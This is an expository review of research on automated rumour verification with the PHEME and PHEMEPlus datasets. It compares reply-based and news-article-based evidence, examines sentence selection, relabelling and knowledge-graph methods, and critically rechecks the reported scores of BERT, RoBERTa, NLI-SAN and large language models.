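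El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web stored before the cut-off, but they didn't test this. Researchers could look up PHEMEPlus's 3,425 distinct non-empty pages in the Internet Archive and replace each with a copy saved before the tweet. Such a copy would show what a reader could have seen at the time, including the sidebar. The selection of pages would still reflect Google's later ranking, though, and many pages may have no early copy. Lu and Setiawan note that an archive copy from after a claim doesn't show that the page was new, so pages without an earlier copy would remain undated.

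## How the task changes when articles stand in for replies

PHEMEPlus keeps every thread in PHEME-5, but Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues did not give the replies to the models in their experiments. The models received the source tweet, sentences from the articles, or both. The results can therefore show whether articles improve on the tweet alone, but not whether they are better than replies.

When news articles replace replies as the evidence, a system has to judge whether an article supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open, rather than interpret other people's reactions to the claim.

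### Reactions and reports

Li, Ni and Kao (2021), in *Meet The Truth*, contrast "subjective" information, such as tweets and comments, with "objective" information, such as encyclopaedia pages. They describe subjective information as plentiful and easy to get but one-sided, noisy and often contradictory, and objective information as comprehensive and consistent but rarer and harder to collect.

Press reports about an unfolding event can conflict, as did those that users cited in the Ottawa thread about the soldier's death. News organisations also start rumours. Zubiaga and colleagues found that news organisations' tweets tended to sound certain and offer evidence, but often started rumours that proved false.

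Replies sometimes pass on what the press is reporting. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (Bilal, Nakov and colleagues, 2024) discusses a tweet saying that a sixth hostage had escaped from the Sydney café. Someone in the thread thought that Channel 7, an Australian broadcaster, was reporting that the escape had agitated the hostage-taker. A human annotator took this as a sign that the escape had happened. A system that just counted stances would record only that one more person believed the rumour.

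Replies arrive quickly, whereas the articles in PHEMEPlus can be hours newer than the tweet. One rumour was that a Germanwings Airbus with 148 people on board had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Akhter and colleagues, who print its evidence, think the tweet probably dates from very early in the incident. But one sentence from the articles describes emergency workers stopping for the night, and another mentions that searchers had found a flight recorder. No article from before the day of the crash could have described it, so the search evidently included articles from the day of the tweet. A system with this evidence has information that the tweet's first readers lacked.

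Support also means something different for the two kinds of evidence. A reply counts as support if its author accepts the rumour, and repeating it is enough. For each thread, Bilal and colleagues selected the reply closest in meaning to the source tweet and asked ChatGPT whether that reply indicated a label. It did in 69% of cases, but most of these replies supported the claim, and some only repeated it. An article supports a claim if its content implies the claim. This test is stricter, but an article that repeats an unconfirmed report can still pass it.

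Silence is hard to interpret, whether in replies or in news articles. A thread without denials may mean that the claim is true, or that nobody replying knew it was false. If no article mentions a claim, journalists may not have heard of it yet, been able to confirm it, or thought it important enough to report. A search engine also makes missing coverage harder to notice, because it returns other articles instead. The models in the PHEMEPlus experiments always received five sentences per rumour, even if none of them was about the claim.

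### The Ottawa soldier in replies and in articles

For example, a tweet about the Ottawa shootings, apparently by the Toronto Star, reported that a Canadian soldier had died, that a guard at Parliament had been wounded, and that Parliament Hill was still in lockdown.

Bilal and colleagues print some of the replies and several machine-written summaries of the thread. One user called for revenge on Muslims and another repeated the tweet almost word for word. According to the summaries, others asked for the source of the confirmation, and one person did not think the soldier was dead. The soldier had died, but Bilal and colleagues' model, which uses only the thread, predicted "unverified", a fair description of the mood in the replies.

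The reply with the most influence on this prediction was the call for revenge, which is not evidence for or against the rumour. Influential replies often seem to be uninformative in this way. When Bilal and colleagues selected the most influential reply in each of 1,233 threads, ChatGPT rated about two thirds of them useless for judging the rumour. An automatic classifier labelled 64% of the useless ones as mere comments.

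Now suppose that a search had returned the three sentences below, which are invented.

| Article sentence | Relation to the tweet |
|---|---|
| Police said the soldier shot in Ottawa had died of his wounds. | Supports the first statement and leaves the other two open |
| Police have lifted the lockdown of Parliament Hill. | Conflicts with the third statement, which may still have been true when posted |
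| A soldier attacked in Quebec earlier this week has died. | Concerns another soldier, despite the similar wording |

If the police were right, the first sentence settles the most important statement, but a system must recognise that both texts refer to the same soldier. To use the second sentence, the system must consider when each text was written. A search limited to the days before the shootings could have found only the third sentence.

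### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

Researchers call this kind of judgement natural language inference, or recognising textual entailment. A system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three relations:

- **Entailment:** someone who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true.
- **Contradiction:** someone who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is false.
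- **Neutral:** the premise leaves the hypothesis open.

For rumour verification, the premise is the article sentence and the hypothesis is the tweet. The PHEME project worked on this early on, and a project report (PHEME, 2016) describes datasets of text pairs and systems trained on them to find contradictions in social media posts.

Entailment, contradiction and neutral do not always correspond to "true", "false" and "unverified", because inference assumes that the premise is true. An article that repeats a false rumour entails it, so verification still requires judging whether the article is reliable. "Neutral" is also much broader than "unverified", since a sentence about the weather in Paris is neutral towards almost any rumour.

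Tweets with several statements are also hard to label, because an article can support one statement and contradict another. An article about the Germanwings crash reported 144 passengers and six crew, 150 people in all, which supports one tweet's report of a crash but contradicts its figure of 148. Strictly, the article contradicts the tweet as a whole, because one wrong detail makes the tweet false. Yet the journalists labelled the rumour "true", presumably because the crash mattered more than the number. Bilal and colleagues estimate, using a rough test based on counting verbs, that 22% of PHEME's claims contain several statements.

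### Choosing five sentences

The models in the 2022 experiments could not take in ten full articles, so Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues reduced them to five sentences per rumour:

1. Use ClausIE, the program that extracts subjects, predicates and objects, to find the important words in the articles. Discard very common words such as "the".
2. Give each sentence a score based on how many of its important words also occur in the tweet.
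3. Ignore sentences with fewer than five words. Reduce the score of longer ones by 2% for every word beyond twenty.
4. Keep the five sentences with the highest scores.

The researchers left out about 1% of the rumours because they had too little text for five sentences. They chose this simple method because other methods may not recognise the rare names and terms that a rumour often depends on.

The table applies the method by hand to three sentences from the Germanwings evidence, assuming that ClausIE keeps all the matching words.

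| Sentence | Words shared with the tweet | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Airbus A320 operated by the Germanwings airline crashed in mountains in southern France" | Airbus, Germanwings, crashed, southern, France | 13 | 5 |
| A report of the route and of 150 deaths | en, route, Barcelona, people | 29 | 3.3 |
| A report of 144 passengers and six crew | Germanwings, carrying, crashed | 15 | 3 |

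The sentence that agrees with the tweet and adds almost nothing scores highest. The two that would show the tweet's number is wrong score lower, partly because "150" and "144" don't match "148". The method also fails to match "Düsseldorf" with the tweet's "Duesseldorf". Choosing sentences by shared words tends to favour restatements of the claim. A correction can still rank highly if it repeats the claim to deny it, but one that gives the right facts in new words is less likely to.

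### How the models use the sentences

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and their own network, NLI-SAN. RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but is trained differently.

BERT and RoBERTa were given the tweet joined to one article sentence at a time and trained to predict the rumour's label from the pair. The predictions for the five pairs were then combined by majority vote. The model therefore never compared two article sentences with each other. If one sentence reported a death and another a retraction, each would produce a separate prediction that counted equally. Predictions from irrelevant sentences also counted, and during training those sentences were given the rumour's label like any other.

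NLI-SAN uses the inference relation explicitly. A version of RoBERTa already trained for inference estimates the probabilities of contradiction, neutrality and entailment for each pair, and another version turns the same pair into a numerical representation. The network then combines the two through attention, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others, using the three probabilities to determine the weights. It joins the results for all the sentences and predicts a single label, so unlike the other two models it can use the sentences together.

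### What the articles added

The researchers used leave-one-event-out testing with three kinds of input: the tweet alone, the article sentences alone, and both. The last row of the table is a baseline, calculated from PHEME-5's label counts, that guesses labels at random in the proportions found in the four training events. Its macro F1 is below the 0.333 that comes from guessing in the whole dataset's proportions, because the left-out event usually has a different mix of labels.

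| Model and input | F1 "false" | F1 "true" | F1 "unverified" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tweet | 0.209 | 0.562 | 0.242 | 0.338 |
| BERT, sentences | 0.140 | 0.645 | 0.099 | 0.295 |
| BERT, both | 0.221 | 0.549 | 0.265 | 0.345 |
| RoBERTa, tweet | 0.211 | 0.549 | 0.232 | 0.331 |
| RoBERTa, sentences | 0.145 | 0.611 | 0.144 | 0.301 |
| RoBERTa, both | 0.384 | 0.600 | 0.279 | 0.421 |
| Guessing in the training proportions | 0.189 | 0.476 | 0.244 | 0.303 |

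Adding articles raised RoBERTa's macro F1 by 0.090 but BERT's by only 0.007. Nearly two thirds of RoBERTa's gain came from the label "false". Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues suggest that the models may be detecting disagreement between false rumours and their evidence, which requires both texts. This is plausible, but BERT received the same sentences and its score for "false" hardly changed.

Given only the sentences, with nothing to check them against, both models did no better than guessing and were heavily biased towards "true", the most common label. On Ferguson, where few rumours are true, their macro F1 was 0.045 and 0.028, close to the 0.023 for always answering "true". This suggests that the article text doesn't reveal the label by itself.

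The tweet alone scored only about 0.03 better than guessing. The researchers infer from this that a rumour's writing style carries some information about its veracity. This is plausible, since some of PHEME's true rumours are early news reports, which probably read differently from an excited bystander's post. True rumours also include a link more often (55%, compared with 48% for the other two labels). Such cues can improve a score without any check of the facts, and a careful hoaxer could imitate them.

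The next table shows macro F1 by event, with NLI-SAN included. The averages in the last row are calculated from the five event scores.

| Event | BERT, tweet | BERT, both | RoBERTa, tweet | RoBERTa, both | NLI-SAN, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 0.306 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.306 | 0.354 |
| Ferguson | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.256 |
| Germanwings crash | 0.315 | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.383 | 0.365 |
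| Ottawa shooting | 0.345 | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.368 | 0.591 |
| Sydney siege | 0.320 | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.347 | 0.458 |
| Average | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.278 | 0.317 | 0.405 |

On some events, whether the articles helped depended on the model. On Germanwings, adding them lowered BERT's score by 0.102 and raised RoBERTa's by 0.123. On Ottawa, BERT's score rose and RoBERTa's fell. Since both models had the same articles, the quality of the evidence can't explain this by itself. Chance differences between training runs may be part of the reason, but Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues report only one score for each setting and no measure of variation.

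RoBERTa's average gain per event was 0.039, less than half its gain on the pooled results, and most of it came from the Germanwings event. The experiment is therefore encouraging but fairly weak evidence that articles help.

The results don't show whether articles are more useful than replies. RoBERTa scores 0.421 with articles, between two thread-based systems, the branch LSTM trained on three tasks (0.396) and SAVED (0.434). The systems differ in design as well as evidence, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the evidence. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues say they were not trying to beat the best systems.

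### The doubtful score for NLI-SAN

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.405 for NLI-SAN and conclude that it did better than BERT but worse than RoBERTa. But that figure is the average of NLI-SAN's scores on the five events, while the figures for BERT and RoBERTa are averages over the three labels, so it is not comparable with theirs. NLI-SAN's F1 scores for the labels are 0.186 for "false", 0.480 for "true" and 0.250 for "unverified", which average 0.305. The final version of the paper, published in the workshop proceedings, has the same numbers.

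If 0.305 is the right figure, NLI-SAN did worse than BERT and RoBERTa did with the tweet alone. Its three label scores are also within 0.006 of those for guessing labels in proportion to their frequency in the training data. The result would then be no evidence that inference relations help with verification, and the claim that NLI-SAN beat BERT would be wrong.

Comparing all the models by their event averages reverses the ranking, with NLI-SAN first at 0.405, against 0.317 for RoBERTa and 0.286 for BERT.

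The two sets of NLI-SAN scores are hard to reconcile. In all six rows for BERT and RoBERTa, the label average is 0.04 to 0.10 higher than the event average, but for NLI-SAN it is 0.10 lower. Perhaps the researchers calculated NLI-SAN's event scores differently, for example by giving common labels more weight, which would make the event comparison unfair as well. Checking this would require rerunning the model. Until then, the 2022 results support using a tweet and articles together in RoBERTa, but not the narrower claim that a separate inference step improves verification.

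### Do replies and outside evidence add to each other?

A year before PHEMEPlus appeared, Li and colleagues built LOSIRD, a system that uses both replies and outside evidence. It detects rumours but does not verify them. Its first part, trained on FEVER, searches Wikipedia for pages about the names in a tweet, extracts relevant sentences, and labels each as supporting the claim, refuting it or giving too little information. The second part represents the thread as a tree and the evidence as a star, with the tweet at the centre and each Wikipedia sentence linked directly to it. It processes the two graphs separately and combines the results to predict "rumour" or "non-rumour".

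LOSIRD had an accuracy of 91.4% on PHEME-5 and 92.5% on PHEME-9. An earlier system from the same research group, which used the conversation but no Wikipedia evidence, scored 90.0% and 91.9%. If the systems were otherwise equal, Wikipedia would have added 1.4 and 0.6 points. Li and colleagues split the threads without separating them by event, so both systems could benefit from recognising an event. They also don't mention a date limit for Wikipedia, so its pages may have described how the events ended.

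Their tests of the evidence itself are more informative. Only about 14.8% of the retrieved sentences supported or refuted a claim. In three simpler models, accuracy tended to fall as they added more unfiltered sentences to the source tweet. When they removed the sentences with too little information, accuracy rose by about 5% on average. PHEMEPlus uses news instead of Wikipedia, so its share of useful sentences may well be higher. But the 2022 experiments had no such filter, and irrelevant sentences may be one reason BERT gained so little.

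LOSIRD was about as accurate with five replies as with 45. Li and colleagues credit Wikipedia for this, but the tweet and first few replies could have been enough for detection.

Later work applies graphs to verification. The model by Bilal and colleagues represents only the thread and the stances of its replies. Its macro F1 on PHEME-5 was 0.405 without stance and 0.434 with it, which matches SAVED's score. Bilal and colleagues mention adding evidence from PHEMEPlus as future work. Akhter and colleagues then built a variant that includes articles. One part of its graph holds the tweets in their original reply structure, and another holds the articles around the claim. A single link connects the source tweet to the centre of the article graph.

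Akhter and colleagues split 399 complex PHEME rumours into single statements, or sub-claims, and used these to test the graph model, which combines tweets with articles. It had a macro F1 of 0.458, compared with 0.419 for a BERT model that used articles without replies. The replies may have contributed nothing to this difference, because the two models also process the articles differently and the graph model was not tested without its tweets. The graph model found only 3.9% of the false sub-claims.

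The sub-claims are a poor test of replies because annotators judged them from the articles alone. They marked a sub-claim "unverified" if the articles had no evidence or conflicted, so even a decisive fact in a reply could not change the label. If someone in the thread showed that a photo was old but no article mentioned it, a system that used the reply to answer "false" would be marked wrong.

None of these studies tests one model on the same rumours with the tweet alone, with replies, with articles, and with both. Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues also leave replies out of their article-based system in *Knowledge Graphs for Real-World Rumour Verification* (2024), although they see them as timely evidence worth adding while more credible sources are lacking. A fair test would need to apply the same cutoff time to replies and articles. Half an hour after a tweet, a popular thread may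 have fifteen replies when the press has published nothing about the claim. By evening there may be several articles, but the replies may be quoting them.

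## When the retrieved news contradicts the label

In *Knowledge Graphs for Real-World Rumour Verification*, Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues found many rumours that PHEME's journalists had labelled "unverified", although articles from a search restricted to dates before the tweet seemed to settle them. This is surprising because the journalists labelled the rumours with hindsight, while a verification system may use only articles from about the time of the tweet. The researchers relabelled these rumours and tested a new verification system on both sets of labels.

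### Relabelling the unverified rumours

Two annotators read the retrieved articles for the unverified rumours and decided whether each rumour was true, false or still unverified. They gave the same answer for 471 of 570 rumours (83%) and disagreed on the other 99. Two people assigning labels at random, in roughly the same proportions as the final labels, would agree about half the time, so reading the articles helped the annotators agree.

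The researchers removed 18 rumours about an "active shooter" because whether they were true depended on the hour. All 18 evidently came from the Ottawa shooting, whose total falls from 470 rumours to 452. Removing such claims is reasonable, but the relabelling covered only unverified rumours, so similar claims that the journalists had labelled true or false stayed in the dataset. One example is the claim that Parliament Hill was in lockdown.

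| Label | Original PHEME-5 | Relabelled version |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,008 | about 1,352 |
| False | 393 | about 409 |
| Unverified | 571 | 193 |
| Total | 1,972 | 1,954 |

The two approximate figures follow from the accuracy of 0.692 that Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues report for always answering "true". They imply that about 344 of the 360 relabelled rumours became true and about 16 became false. True rumours now make up 69% of the dataset, up from 51%, and almost no unverified rumours remain in three of the five events.

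### The evacuation of the Sydney Opera House

One of these rumours was that the Sydney Opera House had been evacuated during the café siege of 15 December 2014. The journalists had labelled it "unverified".

News reports from that day describe the evacuation with varying confidence. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to television channels, the building had been evacuated after a suspicious package was found, but a police spokeswoman could not immediately confirm this. NDTV (2014) published an AFP report in which police mentioned only an "incident" at the Opera House. DW's *Gunmen take hostages in Sydney cafe* attributed the evacuation to local media, while DW's *Gunmen hold dozens hostage at Sydney cafe* stated it as fact.

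Someone who found only the Jerusalem Post's report could reasonably answer "unverified", while someone who found only the last one would answer "true". All four may be based on the same television reports, so finding them all may be weaker confirmation than it seems.

The right label also depends on what the rumour was. DW added that it was unclear whether the package was connected to the siege. If the journalists' story was that the Opera House was a second target, they had good reason to leave it unverified. But someone tweeting within that story might have reported only that people were leaving the building, which an article could confirm.

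No article from before the siege could have reported this evacuation, so the evidence must date from the day of the evacuation or later, and possibly from after the tweet. This example therefore doesn't show that a reader could have settled the rumour when it was posted.

Same-day reporting can also be wrong. According to The Conversation, both the press and social media carried false reports in the first hours of the siege that the Sydney Harbour Bridge had closed and that police were blocking mobile phone signals. An annotator relying on such press articles could have labelled both claims true.

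### Why the articles and the journalists disagree

Google may have returned pages to the researchers that it had not yet indexed, or had ranked much lower, when the journalists labelled the rumours. This could matter for a rumour that only a small local outlet covered, but it is a poor explanation for the Opera House evacuation, which news organisations as far away as Israel and Germany reported. The journalists also didn't depend on searches alone, because they had followed the events continually as they happened, according to Zubiaga and colleagues.

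Later knowledge may also have leaked through the date filter, for instance from pages updated after they were first published. Leakage can explain how an article with an early date could settle a rumour. But it can't easily explain why the journalists left the rumour open, because they too worked after the event and could read the later reports. They lacked only the information that emerged after they finished labelling in 2015.

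A difference in standards is a better explanation. The journalists looked for proof that a whole story was true or false, and labelled it "unverified" if they found none. The annotators judged whether a few articles settled an individual rumour. For example, Zubiaga and colleagues describe the Ferguson robbery story as conjecture, but an article quoting the police could confirm a tweet saying that the police had linked Michael Brown to a robbery, even if his involvement remained unproven. Both groups may therefore have been right, since the journalists were judging the story and the annotators were judging the tweet.

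The annotators may also have been too ready to answer "true". They labelled about 96% of the rumours they settled as true, compared with 72% for the journalists. At the journalists' rate, about 100 of the 360 relabelled rumours would have been labelled false, not 16. The unverified rumours may really have been true more often, but the method is also suspect, because false rumours in PHEME took much longer to resolve than true ones, so early articles are more likely to repeat a false claim than to refute it.

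Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. To save time, the annotators used only the retrieved articles and found it difficult to label rumours as false. They left ambiguous cases unverified, which reduces the risk of wrongly calling a rumour false but probably leaves a disproportionate number of false rumours among the remaining 193.

Different standards probably explain most of the disagreement, and same-day or updated articles made it easier for the annotators to reach a verdict. To check this, researchers could give annotators similar articles for rumours that the journalists had labelled true or false, without showing them those labels. If the annotators called many of the 393 false rumours true, the new labels would be too generous. The relabelling did not include this check because it covered only the unverified rumours.

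For the same reason, the new labels correct the conflict in only one direction. Some rumours that the journalists labelled true or false must have had no decisive article at the time of the tweet, but they kept their labels. Most labels in the relabelled dataset therefore record how a story eventually turned out, while the changed ones record what two people concluded from a limited set of articles.

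A dataset could avoid this by giving each rumour two labels, one for whether it proved true and one for what the evidence justified at a stated time. The Opera House evacuation might have the outcome label "true" and the evidence label "unverified" for the period when police could not confirm it. A system that answered "unverified" for that period would then get credit for judging the evidence correctly, and the dataset would still record the outcome.

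### Linking facts from different articles

The new system, like the PHEMEPlus experiments, uses the source tweet and news articles but not the replies. Its main addition is a knowledge graph, a network in which people, places and other things are points and the relations between them are links. It works in five steps:

1. Search Google for articles about the rumour, with the same kind of date limit as PHEMEPlus.
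2. Score the sentences in those articles by how well they match the tweet, and select the best.
3. Extract triples (subject, relation, object) from the text and join them into a graph.
4. Look for paths of up to three links that connect separate pieces of evidence.
5. Give the tweet and the selected evidence to a classifier, which predicts the label.

The sentence score in step 2 rewards words that match the tweet consecutively, and takes the sentence's length into account. The researchers wanted to capture phrases specific to an event, which a count of single words can miss. A simplified score, not their exact formula, shows the effect:

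$$\text{score} = \frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2 + \dots}{n}$$

Here each $k$ is the length of an unbroken run of words that the sentence shares with the tweet, and $n$ is the number of words in the sentence. Suppose the tweet is "Sydney Opera House evacuated after suspicious package found". The table scores two invented sentences that each share seven words with it.

| Sentence | Matching runs | Calculation | Score |
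|---|---|---|---|
| "The Sydney Opera House was evacuated after a suspicious package was discovered" | One of three words, two of two words | (9 + 4 + 4) / 12 | 1.42 |
| "Police evacuated a house in Sydney after an opera singer found a package" | Seven single words | 7 / 13 | 0.54 |

Counting shared words would score the sentences equally, although the second is about something else. Giving extra weight to runs of consecutive shared words ranks the relevant sentence first. But a sentence denying the claim would also score well, as it would with PHEMEPlus's similarity measures.

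The graph is meant to help when no single sentence contains all the relevant facts. For example, suppose that three articles yield these triples:

- police – evacuated – Opera House
- Opera House – is near – café
- gunman – took hostages in – café

Together they form a path of three links, from the police to the Opera House to the café to the gunman, that connects facts spread over three articles. But the path doesn't show that the evacuation had anything to do with the gunman, and the classifier still has to determine whether the connected facts support the tweet.

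Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues compared several ways of selecting evidence. Their "monolithic" method, which chooses a sentence without using the graph, had a macro F1 of 0.456 on its own, compared with 0.403 and 0.370 for the two graph methods. The best result, 0.489, came from combining the two highest-scoring pieces of evidence from the graph with one sentence chosen by the monolithic method.

The graph therefore seems to add something to ordinary sentences, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the best version had three pieces of evidence while the versions with a single method apparently had one. Three ordinary sentences might have worked just as well. The experiments stopped at three pieces because computing resources were limited.

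### Three versions of the data

The 0.489 is also the headline result of the paper, and it depends on a change to the evidence for unverified rumours. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues tested their system on three versions of PHEME-5, using leave-one-event-out testing:

| Labels | Evidence for unverified rumours | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chosen in the same way as for other rumours | 0.366 |
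| Relabelled | Chosen in the same way as for other rumours | 0.368 |
| Original | Replaced with less relevant sentences | 0.489 |

With the original labels and ordinary evidence, the system scored only slightly above the 0.333 that guessing labels in the dataset's proportions would give. It scored below the 0.421 that RoBERTa achieved in 2022 with a tweet and article sentences.

The researchers suspected that the conflict between labels and evidence was lowering the system's score. If an article confirms a rumour that the journalists left unverified, the system loses points for answering "true". But this direct penalty can't explain such a low score, because a system that reproduced every new label would still have a macro F1 of about 0.78 against the original ones. The conflicting labels could also lower the score by training the classifier to answer "unverified" when the evidence supports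 a claim.

Training and testing on the new labels should have removed much of that harm, yet the score rose by only 0.002. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the very uneven labels. Accuracy was good because the system recognised true rumours, but it did poorly on the few remaining unverified ones, which macro F1 weights as heavily as the true ones. This explanation is plausible, but the new labels have not yet clearly improved macro F1, the measure researchers normally use.

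For the third version, the researchers went back to the original labels and changed the evidence to fit them. They gave each unverified rumour some of the least relevant sentences their search had found, so that the evidence would concern the right event without settling the claim. They stopped adjusting the score for length because the adjustment would have favoured very long sentences when selecting for low scores.

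The annotators had found articles that seemed to confirm about 344 of the 571 unverified rumours. Oddly, the third version removes the conflict by giving the system weaker evidence for those rumours because their old label is "unverified".

### Does the replacement evidence give away the label?

Nobody could prepare evidence this way for a new rumour, because they would need to know its label first. The procedure may also create a shortcut. If unverified rumours always come with poorly matching sentences and other rumours with closely matching ones, a classifier can learn to predict "unverified" whenever the match is poor, without judging whether any article supports or contradicts the tweet.

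A lack of relevant evidence is a legitimate reason to call a rumour unverified, but here the researchers created that lack using the label that the system was supposed to predict.

The scores for individual labels suggest that this helped. The table compares the system with earlier ones on the original labels. KGAT is an existing graph-based system that Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues ran on the same evidence as their own system.

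| System | F1 "false" | F1 "true" | F1 "unverified" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, tweet and ordinary article sentences | 0.384 | 0.600 | 0.279 | 0.421 |
| SAVED | 0.164 | 0.642 | 0.531 | 0.434 |
| VRoC | 0.504 | 0.480 | 0.465 | 0.484 |
| KGAT, replacement evidence | 0.258 | 0.541 | 0.216 | 0.338 |
| Knowledge-graph system, replacement evidence | 0.366 | 0.575 | 0.536 | 0.489 |

The new system is slightly worse than RoBERTa at recognising true and false rumours. Its higher macro F1 comes entirely from unverified rumours, the only group whose evidence the researchers had replaced, so the higher score is weak evidence of better fact checking. This pattern does not prove that the system relies on a shortcut, because the systems differ in other ways and SAVED scored almost as well on unverified rumours without any articles.

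The new system's lead over VRoC is also tiny. The published difference is 0.005, but the new system's scores for the three labels average 0.492, not the published 0.489, so the size of the lead is uncertain even before considering the evidence. VRoC was much better at recognising false rumours.

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues' results table also includes a baseline that always predicts "true", with an accuracy of 0.692 and a macro F1 of 0.273. These figures match the relabelled dataset, but the other systems in the table were scored on the original labels, where the baseline's accuracy is 0.511 and its macro F1 is 0.226. The mistake makes the new system's accuracy of 0.523 look far below the baseline when it is slightly above it.

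The researchers argue that the replacement evidence probably didn't create a shortcut that made unverified rumours too easy to recognise, because KGAT had the same evidence and still recognised them poorly, with an F1 of 0.216. They also cite the weak results of simpler versions of their own system.

KGAT's result shows that the shortcut, if there is one, doesn't help every system, but it is weak evidence of whether the new system used the shortcut. KGAT's macro F1 of 0.338 is about what guessing would give, so KGAT may have learned very little from this evidence.

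The simpler versions of the new system actually strengthen the suspicion. In one experiment, the researchers replaced their sentence score with BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, or with Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which compares texts using a neural network:

| Method for scoring sentences | F1 "false" | F1 "true" | F1 "unverified" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive matching words | 0.316 | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.456 |
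| BM25 | 0.306 | 0.513 | 0.339 | 0.386 |
| DPR | 0.149 | 0.441 | 0.316 | 0.302 |

The new score beat BM25 by 0.184 on unverified rumours, but by only 0.010 on false ones and 0.015 on true ones. This is probably because it separates relevant from irrelevant sentences more sharply, which makes the replacement evidence easier to recognise. If its main benefit were finding better evidence for or against a claim, results on true and false rumours should have improved more.

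A more direct test would be to train the system as before but choose evidence for every test rumour in the same way, without using its label. If the score fell back towards 0.366, the replacement evidence would account for most of the gain. A second test would be to train a classifier on only the sentences' match scores. How well it identified unverified rumours would show how much a system could gain from the shortcut.

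A test with only true and false rumours avoids the problem, because the researchers didn't replace the evidence for these. On this test, the new system had a macro F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.558 for SAVED and 0.516 for BERT. This is better evidence that the articles help, although the systems also differ in design. The new system is still far from reliable, since guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5, and its accuracy of 0.682 is below the 0.72 that always answering "true" would get on PHEME-5's true and false rumours.

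### Testing on COVID-19 rumours

The researchers' strongest argument comes from COVID-RV, the set of COVID-19 conversations labelled only true or false. They trained their system on PHEME with the replacement evidence, then tested it on COVID-RV without further training, using articles collected through Google. Since COVID-RV has no "unverified" label, nobody could use that label to choose evidence for the test.

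The system's F1 was 0.59 for true rumours and 0.46 for false ones, an average of 0.53. The best earlier system trained on PHEME, SAVED, averaged 0.35. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues report that the system needed the replacement evidence to get any reasonable result on COVID-RV, and they take this as a sign that it learned something useful from that evidence.

A system trained on the original evidence would often have encountered supporting articles paired with the label "unverified", and might have repeated that answer on COVID-RV, where it is always wrong. With the replacement evidence, it would have learned to answer "true" or "false" when an article closely matched the claim.

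Learning to avoid the "unverified" label could raise the score considerably without making the system much better at distinguishing true from false. Choosing at random between "true" and "false" gives an average F1 of about 0.49 on COVID-RV, whereas choosing at random among all three labels gives about 0.39. Much of the improvement from 0.35 to 0.53 could therefore come from avoiding "unverified". The system's F1 of 0.46 for false rumours is below the 0.55 that choosing at random between "true" and "false" would give.

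Some earlier systems also did better under other conditions. Kochkina and colleagues report a version of SAVED that was given unlabelled COVID-19 tweets and trained on Twitter15 instead of PHEME. Its F1 scores averaged 0.43 (0.34 for true rumours and 0.52 for false ones). Their best result with only two labels was 0.520, nearly the same as the new system's 0.53. That comparison favours the older systems, which could not lose points by answering "unverified", but it suggests that the large gap is partly due to the choice of labels.

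COVID-RV also suits a system that uses articles better than PHEME does. Its false claims came from Wikipedia's coverage of misconceptions about COVID-19, and people repeated many of them over months, so a search could find pages that already refuted them. Its labels are based on each tweet's own claim, so they should conflict less often with the articles. The result is encouraging for claims that somebody has already investigated, but rumours in the first hours of a siege are harder to verify.

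## What language models have scored on PHEME and PHEMEPlus

Nearly all the systems covered so far learned from PHEME's labels. A large language model can return a verdict without them, from a prompt containing the rumour and perhaps some evidence. It needs no training threads, so no event has to be held out for testing, although its original training data may have included text about all five events.

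In the best verification result so far, Claude 3 Sonnet correctly judged 80% of 500 selected PHEMEPlus rumours. Always answering "true" would have scored 72%.

### Asking about the tweet alone

*Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 28 test rumours of RumourEval 2017. The prompts included the text of the source tweet but no replies or articles. The table gives accuracy for prompts without worked examples.

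| Answers allowed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.679 | 0.714 |
| True, false or unverified | 0.643 | 0.393 |
| First "verified" or "unverified", then true or false | 0.429 | 0.357 |

GPT-4's scores depend heavily on whether the prompt lets it answer "unverified". Its best score, without that option, corresponds to 20 of the 28 rumours, four more than the competition's baseline. With the option, it got nine fewer right. In the two-step version, most of the models' answers were "unverified", even for rumours that journalists had shown to be false. These answers were reasonable, because the three-label prompt defined "unverified" as a tweet that "cannot be verified from data sources", and the models had no sources to consult.

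With 28 rumours, each one accounts for 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. The models also ran at a fairly high temperature (0.8), which makes answers vary from run to run. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did badly at labelling the stance of replies, with accuracies of 0.620 and 0.580 respectively. Always answering "comment" would score 0.741.

*Reinforcement Tuning for Detecting Stances and Debunking Rumors Jointly* (2024) reports much higher scores for a system that does learn from PHEME. One language model labels the stance of replies, another predicts veracity from the claim and selected replies, and a third component learns which machine-labelled examples to keep for training. The task has four labels because it includes non-rumours. On a test set drawn from RumourEval, the tuned system had a macro F1 of 0.804, while Llama 2 without tuning scored 0.450 or 0.465, depending on the prompt. Replacing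 the tuned language models with the much smaller BERT still gave 0.780, so most of the gain must come from the training method.

These figures need checking, however. Accuracy is a weighted average of the F1 scores for the individual labels:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_c w_c \, F1_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{\text{answers with label } c + \text{rumours with label } c}{2 \times \text{all rumours}}$$

When each rumour has one label, micro F1 should equal accuracy, and it can't be higher than the best single-label F1. Yet in the results table, prompted Llama 2 has a micro F1 of 0.758 and a best single-label F1 of only 0.678. At least one of these numbers must measure something other than what its name suggests.

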